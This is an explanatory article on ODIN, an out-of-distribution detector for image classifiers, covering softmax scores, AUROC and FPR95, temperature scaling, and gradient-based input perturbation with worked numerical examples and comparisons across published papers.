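# Input perturbation in out-of-distribution detectors such as ODIN: what it costs at inference and what it gains

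## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is one judged?

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside a classifier and flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a classifier of animals, a photograph of a car is OOD. Researchers in this field usually use OOD to mean inputs from new classes, not poor-quality images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of some 40 detection methods, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer.

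A detector usually computes a single score for each input and compares it with a threshold. A post-hoc detector does this using an already trained classifier, without retraining it. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a post-hoc detector that uses extra computation on every input to try to produce a more informative score. The simpler detector it builds on needs almost no computation beyond the classification itself, so ODIN has to outperform it by enough to justify the extra computation.

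### From image to softmax score

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one for each of three colours at each pixel. The network transforms this list layer by layer, and the last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means more evidence for that class. Running an input through the network to get its output is called a forward pass.

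The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(class i) = exp(logit i) / [exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit N)]

Suppose a classifier sorts images into cats, dogs and trucks, and gives one image logits of 4, 2 and 0. Dividing each logit's exponential (about 54.6, 7.4 and 1) by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The largest, 86.7%, is the softmax score, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

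The formula has no option for "none of these", so the classifier must divide 100% among cat, dog and truck even when the image shows an airplane. The formula also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 1, −1 and −3 give the same 86.7% for "cat", although the evidence for every class has dropped by three. An image that looks very little like a cat can therefore score high if it looks even less like a dog or a truck.

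Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general objection on this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, since training gave the network no reason to learn anything else. The softmax score measures how confident the network is about which known label fits, not whether the input belongs with the training data. An ambiguous ID image therefore scores low and a confidently misclassified OOD image scores high, and moving the threshold reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other.

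### The 2016 baseline and its weakness

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, nevertheless proposed using the softmax score as a detector. The detector accepts an input if its score is above a threshold and flags it otherwise. They did not regard the score as a trustworthy probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. They explained that exponentials grow fast, so a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a lot. In the example above, raising the cat's logit from 4 to 6 raises its probability from 86.7% to 98%. The baseline still works because unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones, even when both score high.

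That tendency is not guaranteed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that it fails badly on distant inputs for ReLU networks, a very common family. The units in these networks pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, which makes the whole network a patchwork of linear functions. When almost any input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually enters a patch that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to the multiplier, so the softmax score approaches 100%. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the network's weights.

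Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not directly cover real images. But Hein and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on real images. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which contain none of the ten classes.

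The baseline is still used despite this weakness. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) treat it as the standard of comparison for a neighbouring task, detecting a classifier's mistakes on classes it knows. They describe the same weakness in that task, where deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed. Part of the problem is that the score discards much of the network's information about an image. One network they examine summarises each image in 768 numbers before computing the logits, and around any image, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave the softmax score practically unchanged.

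### Two measures: FPR95 and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors because, if OOD inputs are rare, a detector that accepts every input will be right nearly all the time. Researchers mostly report two other metrics, and ten made-up softmax scores are enough to show how to compute both.

| Images | Softmax scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.62 |
| Five OOD images | 0.95, 0.71, 0.58, 0.45, 0.33 |

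FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only five ID images, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, so the threshold has to be 0.62. Two of the five OOD images, scoring 0.95 and 0.71, also clear it, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The five ID and five OOD images here form 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five OOD images, those at 0.94 and 0.88 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than three. That makes 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies.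 This area equals the probability. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest calling anything above 90% excellent and 80% to 90% good, though they admit the scale is debatable.

A large drop in FPR95 can come with only a small change in AUROC. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.75 instead of 0.62, FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 84% to 88%. This is because FPR95 is sensitive to the few ID images with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC depends on how all the images are ranked.

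Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that researchers compute FPR95 in two opposite ways, often without saying which. Some report the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Others report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all five OOD images means rejecting every score up to 0.95, which also rejects three of the five ID images, so the same detector gets 60% under the second definition instead of 40%. Liang and colleagues use the first definition in the ODIN paper. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the class to detect, which implies the second. AUROC is 84% either way, so it is safer for comparing results across papers.

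On these measures the softmax baseline does better than its inflated confidence would suggest. In the experiment with noise and handwritten digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 90%, because real digits scored even higher than the noise. For CIFAR-10 images against photographs of scenes, it was 95%. But a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be one that few people would want to deploy. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested on house numbers had an AUROC of 85%, which is "good" on the scale above. Its FPR95 was 78%, meaning that a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images would also have let through almost four in five of the house numbers.

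### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Results also depend heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also differ in visual style.

The usual near-OOD dataset for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images of the same size. The two share no classes, but their images come from the same larger pool, so style doesn't reveal which dataset an image belongs to. Some classes are also very close in meaning. *OODformer* (2021) cites "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100, and a person might well call both trucks. SVHN, a collection of house-number images, is a common far-OOD dataset because it shows digits and no animals or vehicles.

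Near-OOD detection is usually harder than far-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that the softmax baseline's AUROC averaged 88.0% on two near-OOD collections and 90.7% on four far-OOD ones. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gap was wider, with 76.0% for near-OOD and 85.2% for far-OOD. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why images that resemble the training data are harder to detect. They trained a network only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's internal features lay from those of the training classes reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

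The labels "near" and "far" are partly a matter of convention, though. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for an obvious notion of similar content, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD collections by how well existing detectors did on them, and "near" there means difficult. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the distance between collections with a separate image model and found that house numbers fell in a middle group relative to CIFAR-10. For the network of Hein and colleagues, house numbers were harder to detect than CIFAR-100, the reverse of the expected order, with an FPR95 of 78% against 72%. The groupings are still stable enough for comparing papers. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same two near-OOD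 and four far-OOD collections for CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues did three years earlier.

### Gradients, and an attack that uses them

The input gradient of the softmax score is a list with one entry per pixel value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel value changes. If the score is 0.80 and one entry is 0.5, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005, to 0.805.

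A backward pass computes all these rates at once by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the pixels. Without it, finding them would mean altering each of the 3,072 values in turn and rerunning the network each time. Backward passes are routine in training, where they supply the gradients for adjusting the network's weights. A trained classifier in ordinary use needs only forward passes.

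Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the input gradient to make classifiers err. Their fast gradient sign method computes an altered image x̃ from the original image x:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the true label, and J is the loss that training is meant to reduce, which rises as the probability of the true label falls. The gradient of J with respect to the image is ∇ₓ J, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the method is fast because it needs only one backward pass.

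According to Goodfellow and colleagues, imperceptible changes can matter so much because they all push the same way. If a logit is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign adds ε × m × n to the sum. With 3,072 values, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, this is about 3.1. In the earlier example, adding 3.1 to the dog's logit would take it from 2 to 5.1, past the cat's 4. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

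In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007 changed a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" without visibly changing the photograph. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.1, one network misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

ODIN divides every logit by a large number, the temperature, before taking the softmax. It also shifts every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the softmax score, then scores the altered image. This shift has the opposite aim to an adversarial attack and doesn't require the true label.

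## What does temperature scaling change, and why is it nearly free?

With ODIN's temperature T included, the softmax formula becomes:

p(class i; T) = exp(logit i / T) / [exp(logit 1 / T) + exp(logit 2 / T) + … + exp(logit N / T)]

The score is still the largest of these probabilities, and at T = 1 it is the ordinary softmax score. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits, which evens out the probabilities. In the earlier three-class example, with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probability of "cat" falls from 86.7% at T = 1 to 40.2% at T = 10 and 33.4% at T = 1000. As T grows, the probability of every class approaches 1/N, which is one third here.

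Dividing the logits by T never changes which one is largest, so the predicted label stays the same. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the images' scores rank against each other, so temperature can improve detection only by changing that ranking, not just by lowering every score.

With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how inputs rank by score. The score is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), where the gap is the larger logit minus the smaller, so a larger gap means a higher score at any temperature. With three or more classes the ranking can change, because the new score depends on all the original probabilities and not just the largest (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, 2025). *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example in which one input scores 0.576 and another 0.512 at T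 = 1, but at T = 3 the first scores 0.411 and the second 0.428.

### An example where temperature corrects the order

Suppose a classifier's four classes are cat, dog, car and truck. A photograph of a cat that looks rather like a dog gets logits of 8, 7, 0 and 0. A photograph of an airplane, which is OOD, gets 5, 2, 2 and 2. The softmax score at T = 1 is about 0.73 for the cat and 0.87 for the airplane, so any threshold that accepts the cat also accepts the airplane.

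The cat scores low because it resembles two known classes. Its "dog" logit is only 1 below the top, so "dog" takes 27% of the probability, while "car" and "truck" together take less than 0.1%. At T = 1 the score depends almost entirely on the class closest to the top, so it makes practically no difference whether the distant classes are 8 or 80 below. For the airplane, no other logit is close to the top one, but none is far below it either.

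A higher temperature gives the distant classes more influence:

| T | Cat (ID) | Airplane (OOD) | Cat, rescaled | Airplane, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.870 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.599 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.310 | 3.99 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.2607 | 0.2557 | 5.46 | 2.96 |
| 1000 | 0.25106 | 0.25056 | 5.65 | 3.00 |

The order of the two scores flips at a temperature of about 1.9. At T = 1000, both scores are barely above 1/4, but the cat's is higher, and a threshold of 0.2508 separates the two images.

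The last two columns show T × (N − 1/score) / (N − 1), which rescales the scores so that their spread doesn't shrink toward zero at high T. This doesn't change the ranking at any given temperature. As T grows, the values approach 5.67 for the cat and 3 for the airplane, which are the average distances from the top logit to the other three: (1 + 8 + 8) / 3 and (3 + 3 + 3) / 3.

### Why a large temperature ranks images by their average gap

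Liang and colleagues derive this limit in the ODIN paper. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the top logit and logit i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(top logit / T) gives

score = 1 / [exp(−Δ₁/T) + exp(−Δ₂/T) + … + exp(−Δ_N/T)]

The top class has a gap of zero and contributes exactly 1 to the sum. When T is much larger than the gaps, each of the other terms is close to 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²), the start of the Taylor series for the exponential. Two averages over the other N − 1 classes then summarise the sum:

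- U1 is the average gap, the mean of Δᵢ.
- U2 is the average squared gap, the mean of Δᵢ².

Substituting them gives

score ≈ 1 / [N − ((N − 1)/T) × (U1 − U2/(2T))]

N and T are the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on U1 − U2/(2T). A larger average gap (U1) raises the score and a larger average squared gap (U2) lowers it, but the effect of U2 shrinks toward zero as T grows. Since U1 is N/(N − 1) times the top logit minus the mean of all the logits, the softmax score at a very high temperature ranks images by that difference.

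For the cat, U1 is 5.67 and U2 is 43. At T = 10, the U2 term subtracts 2.15 from U1, more than a third of its value. At T = 100 it subtracts 0.2, and at T = 1000 only 0.02. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues found that when they varied the temperature without perturbing the images, detection improved as T rose, then levelled off above about 100. They also proved that, as T grows, the error rate converges to a constant that depends only on how U1 is distributed among ID and OOD images. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) puts the levelling-off at 1000 and fixes T there. According to ODIN's analysis, choosing 1000 over 100 makes little difference.

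The approximation is not valid at T = 1, where it gives a denominator of 51.5 for the cat instead of the true 1.37. It therefore shows what happens at high temperatures, but it can't by itself explain why the ordinary softmax score does worse. A theorem in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022), which concerns sorting users' requests by purpose, provides part of the explanation. If two inputs have equal scores at T = 1, the one whose remaining logits are more uneven scores at least as high at any T above 1. For example, an image with logits of 5, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.9 has the same score as the cat at T = 1, about 0.73. But its average gap is 2.1 against the cat's 5.67, so the cat scores higher once the temperature rises.

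### Why familiar images tend to have larger gaps

Temperature scaling helps only if ID images have larger average gaps than OOD images. Liang and colleagues measured this average gap, U1, on a DenseNet image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10, and found that it was generally larger for CIFAR-10 images than for OOD images. They suggest this is because networks make more confident predictions on the kind of data they were trained on.

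They also found that, among images with similar U1, ID images tended to have a much higher U2. U2 equals U1 squared plus the variance of the gaps, so at equal U1 a higher U2 means that the remaining logits are more spread out. They attribute this spread to some known classes sharing features while others don't. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog produced a "cat" logit close to the top one and much lower logits for the vehicles. An OOD patch cropped from a Tiny ImageNet photograph also produced one large logit, but the rest were close together. The made-up cat and airplane above follow the same pattern.

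Temperature alone made a large difference for this network. When Liang and colleagues tuned both of ODIN's settings on cropped scene photographs, the best perturbation size was zero and the best temperature was 1000. With those settings, FPR95 on shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs fell from 40.7% to 14.9%. On a Wide ResNet, another common type of classifier, it fell less, from 45.6% to 32.9%.

The pattern weakens for near-OOD images. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD. A photograph of an apple, a known class, and one of a red pepper, an unknown one, produced very similar logits. In both cases the second and third largest logits were close to the largest. With so little difference between the logits, no temperature can separate the two images well.

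The temperatures that Liang and colleagues chose for their main tests also show that higher isn't always better. They tried ten values from 1 to 1000, along with a range of perturbation sizes, for 66 combinations of network, training data and OOD dataset. They chose 1000 in 55 cases and 1, which means no temperature scaling, in the other 11. All 11 involved either synthetic noise or the 20 held-out classes.

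Giving every gap equal weight may also be a mistake when there are many classes. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose LogitGap, a detector whose basic score is exactly U1, computed from the logits with no softmax or temperature. They found that the lowest logits, from classes unrelated to the image, overlap heavily between ID and OOD images and mostly add noise, so LogitGap usually averages only the gaps to the highest-ranked classes. They tested it on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches each class name, using 100 ImageNet classes. Keeping between 20% and 50% of the logits worked best. With 20%, the average FPR95 was 44.2%, compared with 49.9% for the softmax score.

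Liang, Hou and colleagues also argue that LogitGap's advantage over the softmax score grows with temperature. For the basic version, which uses all the logits, this conflicts with the limit in the ODIN paper. As T rises, the softmax ranking converges to the ranking by U1, so any performance difference between the two must disappear. A stronger argument for LogitGap is that it can leave out the noisy logits, which a very high temperature cannot do.

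### Calibration uses the same formula for a different purpose

Temperature scaling is better known as a way to calibrate a classifier's probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. They found that modern networks are usually overconfident. To correct this, they chose the T that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels of a held-out set of ID images. For one network with 100 classes, this cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

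ODIN's temperature makes the model's probabilities much less well calibrated. The DenseNet that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 labels about 95% of test images correctly, yet at T = 1000 its confidence in every label is close to 10%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that calibration uses a much milder temperature and considers only ID data, whereas ODIN's score is meant to separate ID from OOD inputs and may no longer mean anything as a probability. This is harmless if the score is used only for detection. A system that also reports its confidence to users should compute that separately, at a calibrated temperature.

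A calibrated temperature can still change the ranking somewhat, and some detectors rely on that. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares methods including TempScale, which calibrates the classifier and then uses the ordinary softmax score. A contest entry on recognising new classes, *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (2024), reports a best temperature of only 1.1. That would be too low to correct the order in the example of the cat and the airplane.

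### The cost is one division per class

The softmax baseline already runs the network once and computes the exponential of each logit. Temperature scaling adds one division per logit, which means ten per image for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. It needs no second forward pass and no gradients. By comparison, if a network's last layer receives 768 numbers per image, that layer needs 768 multiplications per logit, or 768,000 for ImageNet, in addition to the computation in the earlier layers.

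Guo and colleagues implement temperature scaling as a single step that multiplies the logits by 1/T before the softmax. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T in advance has the same effect and avoids this step. A detector can also subtract the mean logit from the top logit, which gives the ranking that temperature scaling approaches as T grows, without computing any exponentials. Other detectors also use the logits directly, for example by taking the top logit alone as the score.

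Choosing T also takes little compute. Guo and colleagues fit their temperature in a fraction of a second. For detection without a perturbation, a researcher can run the network once on a set of test images, save the logits and try any number of temperatures on them. This shortcut doesn't work with the perturbation, because T also affects the input gradient and every new perturbation size produces a different image, which has to go through the network again.

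## How does ODIN perturb an image, and why should that help?

Temperature scaling only makes different use of logits that the network has already computed. ODIN's other step, the input perturbation, obtains new information by changing the image slightly and running the network again. Liang and colleagues process each image in this order:

1. Run the original image through the network. The class with the largest logit is the predicted class.
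2. Divide the logits by T, take the softmax, and compute the input gradient of the logarithm of the predicted class's probability. This takes a backward pass.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises that probability.
4. Run the altered image through the network and compute its softmax score at the same T.
5. Accept the image as ID if the new score is above a threshold, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

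For an accepted image, the system reports the class the network predicted from the original image. ODIN uses the altered image only for detection, so it never changes the classifier's predictions.

ODIN uses the predicted class, so it needs no true labels. Because the OOD images aren't identified in advance, it pushes every image towards higher confidence. This can improve detection only if ID images gain more confidence than OOD images do.

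ODIN changes each pixel value only slightly. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.0014 for six of their seven OOD collections. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and ordinary image files divide that range into 255 steps, so 0.0014 is about a third of a step. Saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round every pixel value back to the original. The adversarial attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moved each value by about one step in their example of a panda misclassified as a gibbon.

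The same ε can change an image by different amounts in different papers. Most networks rescale pixel values first, typically by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.25. Liang and colleagues' *ODIN* code corrects for this, so its ε refers to the 0-to-1 pixel scale. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the perturbations of a related detector directly to the rescaled values, so the same ε changes the image about a quarter as much.

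### The two minus signs in the formula

Liang and colleagues write the perturbation as

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

where S(x; T) is the softmax score at temperature T. The two minus signs cancel, because reversing the sign of every gradient entry and then subtracting is the same as adding:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The longer form reflects how programmers compute the step. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The *ODIN* code treats the predicted class as correct, computes this loss from the logits divided by T, and subtracts ε times the sign of the loss gradient from the image. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) also describes the perturbation as a single gradient step that reduces the loss for the predicted class. At T = 1, if the prediction is right, the step is the exact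 reverse of the one in the adversarial attack.

Taking the logarithm doesn't affect the direction of the step, since a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together.

In *Learning ODIN*, Jevnisek and Avidan (2022) print the perturbation formula with one minus sign instead of two, which would lower the score. ODIN compares the perturbed image's score with a threshold, so an image that starts with a high score and gains little can still pass. *Learning ODIN* incorrectly describes the method as comparing the change in the score with the threshold.

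### How far the score rises

Write gⱼ for the rate at which the log score changes as pixel value j changes. ODIN moves that value by ε · sign(gⱼ). For small changes, the effect on the log score is roughly the sum of each movement times its rate:

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) + Σⱼ ε · sign(gⱼ) · gⱼ = log S(x) + ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|

The last step holds because any number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value. The log score therefore rises by ε times the sum of the absolute input gradients. Taking exponentials gives the score itself:

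S(x̃) ≈ S(x) · exp(ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|)

Under this approximation, no other change of at most ε per pixel value raises the score more. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same argument to show that their attack does the most damage possible within such a limit.

Suppose an ID image and an OOD image each have 3,072 pixel values and a softmax score of 0.6 at T = 1, so the softmax baseline can't distinguish them. The average absolute gradient is 0.10 for the ID image and 0.04 for the OOD image, and ε is 0.001.

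| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average absolute gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Sum over 3,072 values | 307.2 | 122.9 |
| Rise in log score | 0.307 | 0.123 |
| New score | 0.82 | 0.68 |

A threshold of 0.75 now separates the two images. Changing one typical pixel value of the ID image would raise its score only from 0.6 to 0.60006, but the perturbation changes all 3,072 values, each in the direction that raises the score. The perturbation can also correct the order when the ID image starts with a lower score than the OOD image. With the same gradients, an ID image that started at 0.51 would end at 0.69, just above the OOD image.

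If both images had an average gradient of 0.10, both would end at 0.82 and the extra computation would gain nothing. If the OOD image had the larger gradient, the perturbation would give it the higher score. The perturbation therefore helps if ID images have larger gradients than OOD images with the same score. If gradients simply rose with the score, they would add no information to it.

ODIN never uses the size of the gradient directly. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which proposes a detector based on gradients alone, notes that ODIN uses gradients only implicitly and still takes its score from the network's output. If the approximation in the formula above holds, adding ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ| to the original log score should give nearly the same result without the second forward pass.

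### Do ID images really have larger gradients?

Liang and colleagues measured the sum of absolute gradients on their CIFAR-10 DenseNet at T = 1000 and found that it tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images. Among images with the same softmax score, which is the comparison that matters, the average sum was also larger for ID images. They report a similar pattern at T = 1.

ID images tend to be more sensitive to the perturbation than OOD images, though not in every case, and the ODIN paper doesn't really explain why. It notes that this tendency agrees with research on adversarial attacks, where small changes to ordinary images change the softmax score a lot. That research shows that ID images are sensitive, but not that OOD images are less so.

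The perturbation sizes they chose suggest that the difference also depends on the network. For cropped scene photographs, the best ε was zero on all three of their CIFAR-10 networks, but 0.0038, close to the largest value they tried, on all three networks trained on the full CIFAR-100. The difference also seems to shrink for near-OOD images. When they trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the best ε was only 0.0002 for the 20 held-out classes, compared with at least 0.002 for every other OOD collection.

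Jevnisek and Avidan repeated the gradient measurement on another CIFAR-10 network and also found larger sums for ID images than for images from five OOD collections. These collections were mostly of the same kinds as in the original tests, so the replication confirms the result but doesn't extend it much.

They then tried to enlarge the difference by adding a term to the training loss that compares the gradient for the correct class with the gradients for the others. ODIN's AUROC, averaged over ten OOD datasets, rose from 89.1% to 93.6% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It barely changed on a larger ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and fell from 84.5% to 82.0% on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

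The improvement on the smaller network is hard to attribute to the gradients. The new training also widened the average gap between the top logit and the others for ID images, which would help ODIN even without a perturbation. The loss as printed would also reward a relatively smaller gradient for the correct class, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

### Why a large ε makes detection worse

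The first-order formula treats each gradient as constant while the pixel values change. If ε doubles to 0.002 in the example above, the formula gives the ID image a score of 1.11, but the true score is a probability and has to level off below 1. Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse when ε was very large, and suggest that the omitted terms had become too large to ignore.

Chen and colleagues found a more striking failure of the approximation. When they moved images a large step in the direction that should lower the score, many of the OOD scores rose instead.

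A large ε could also hurt detection even if the formula were exact. The new log score is the original log score plus ε times the gradient sum, so as ε grows, the gradients increasingly outweigh the network's original confidence. Suppose an ID image has a score of 0.6 and a gradient sum of 100, while an OOD image has a score of 0.3 and an unusually large sum of 300. With ε at 0.001, the scores become 0.66 and 0.40, which keeps the ID image higher. With ε at 0.004, they become 0.90 and nearly 1.00, so the OOD image scores higher. The best ε has to balance the original confidence against the gradients, both of which are imperfect signals, and finding it without OOD examples is a separate problem.

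### How temperature changes the gradient

The log score is the top logit divided by T, minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Differentiating it with respect to the pixel values gives

∇ log S = (1/T) · [∇(top logit) − Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇(logit i)]

where pᵢ is the probability of class i at temperature T. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

∇ log S = (1/T) · Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇Δᵢ

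where Δᵢ is again the gap between the top logit and logit i. The gradient is thus a weighted sum of the gradients of the gaps, and the weights are the probabilities of the classes that the network did not predict. The top class drops out because its own gap is always zero.

At T = 1, those weights add up to 1 minus the softmax score, so they total 0.4 when the score is 0.6, 0.01 when it is 0.99 and 0.0001 when it is 0.9999. If the gaps are equally sensitive to the pixels, the gradient is 40 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.6. It nearly vanishes for very confident predictions because a score of 0.9999 has almost no room to rise.

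At a very high temperature, every probability is close to 1/N, so the weights add up to about (N − 1)/N. With ten classes that is 0.9, however confident the network is. The gradient becomes

∇ log S ≈ [(N − 1) / (N · T)] · ∇U1

where U1 is the average gap, the quantity that decides the ranking at high temperatures. The perturbation then moves each pixel value in the direction that widens the average gap.

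For the photograph of a cat with logits of 8, 7, 0 and 0, T strongly affects which gaps the perturbation widens. At T = 1, the weight on the gap to "dog" is 0.27 and the weights on the gaps to "car" and "truck" are about 0.0002 each, so the step mainly widens the gap between "cat" and "dog". At T = 1000, all three weights are about 0.25.

### Taking the sign discards the scale

The factor 1/T makes the gradient far smaller at T = 1000, but it shrinks every entry equally and doesn't change their signs, so each pixel value still moves by the full ε. If ODIN instead moved pixels in proportion to the gradient, a temperature of 1000 would nearly eliminate the perturbation unless ε were much larger. Even at T = 1, a proportional step would hardly change the images classified most confidently.

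The rise in the log score does shrink with 1/T. But so do the differences in log score between images, so the effect on the ranking remains. At high T, the ranking depends on

U1(x̃) ≈ U1(x) + ε · Σⱼ |∂U1/∂xⱼ|

which no longer contains T. The sign only fixes how far the pixels move. How far the score moves still depends on the size of the gradient, and that is where the useful difference between ID and OOD images comes in.

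Software can get these details wrong. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, from the pytorch-ood library of OOD detectors, divides the logits by T but then passes them to a loss function meant for log probabilities. The resulting step raises the top logit without taking the others into account. T then only scales the gradient, so taking the sign removes its effect. The code also computes the final score without temperature, so with the default loss, changing the temperature setting doesn't change the result.

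If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the library's default ε of 0.05 is more than 12 times the largest value that Liang and colleagues tried. A researcher who uses the library's defaults learns little about how ODIN performs with the settings they tested.

### Evidence that seems to contradict the premise

Chen and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 networks, the same small perturbation moved the softmax scores of OOD images more than those of ID images, which is the opposite of what ODIN needs. They argue that ODIN raises the network's false confidence in near-OOD images while leaving its already high confidence in ID images unchanged.

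The temperature can account for much of the disagreement. Suppose that a ten-class network gives an ID image a gap of 10 between the top logit and each of the others, and gives an OOD image gaps of 3. A perturbation widens the ID image's gaps by 1.5 and the OOD image's by 0.5:

| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| Each gap | 10 → 11.5 | 3 → 3.5 |
| Score at T = 1 | 0.9996 → 0.9999 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
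| Score at T = 1000 | 0.10090 → 0.10104 | 0.10027 → 0.10032 |

At T = 1, the OOD score rises by 0.10 and the ID score by only 0.0003, although the ID image's gaps widened three times as much as the OOD image's. At T = 1000, the ID score rises about three times as much as the OOD score.

Chen and colleagues' findings and Liang and colleagues' findings can both be correct because they made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues measured shifts in the ordinary softmax score across all images, and most in-distribution images already have scores near 1, which can barely rise. Liang and colleagues compared images with equal scores, which can rise by the same amount.

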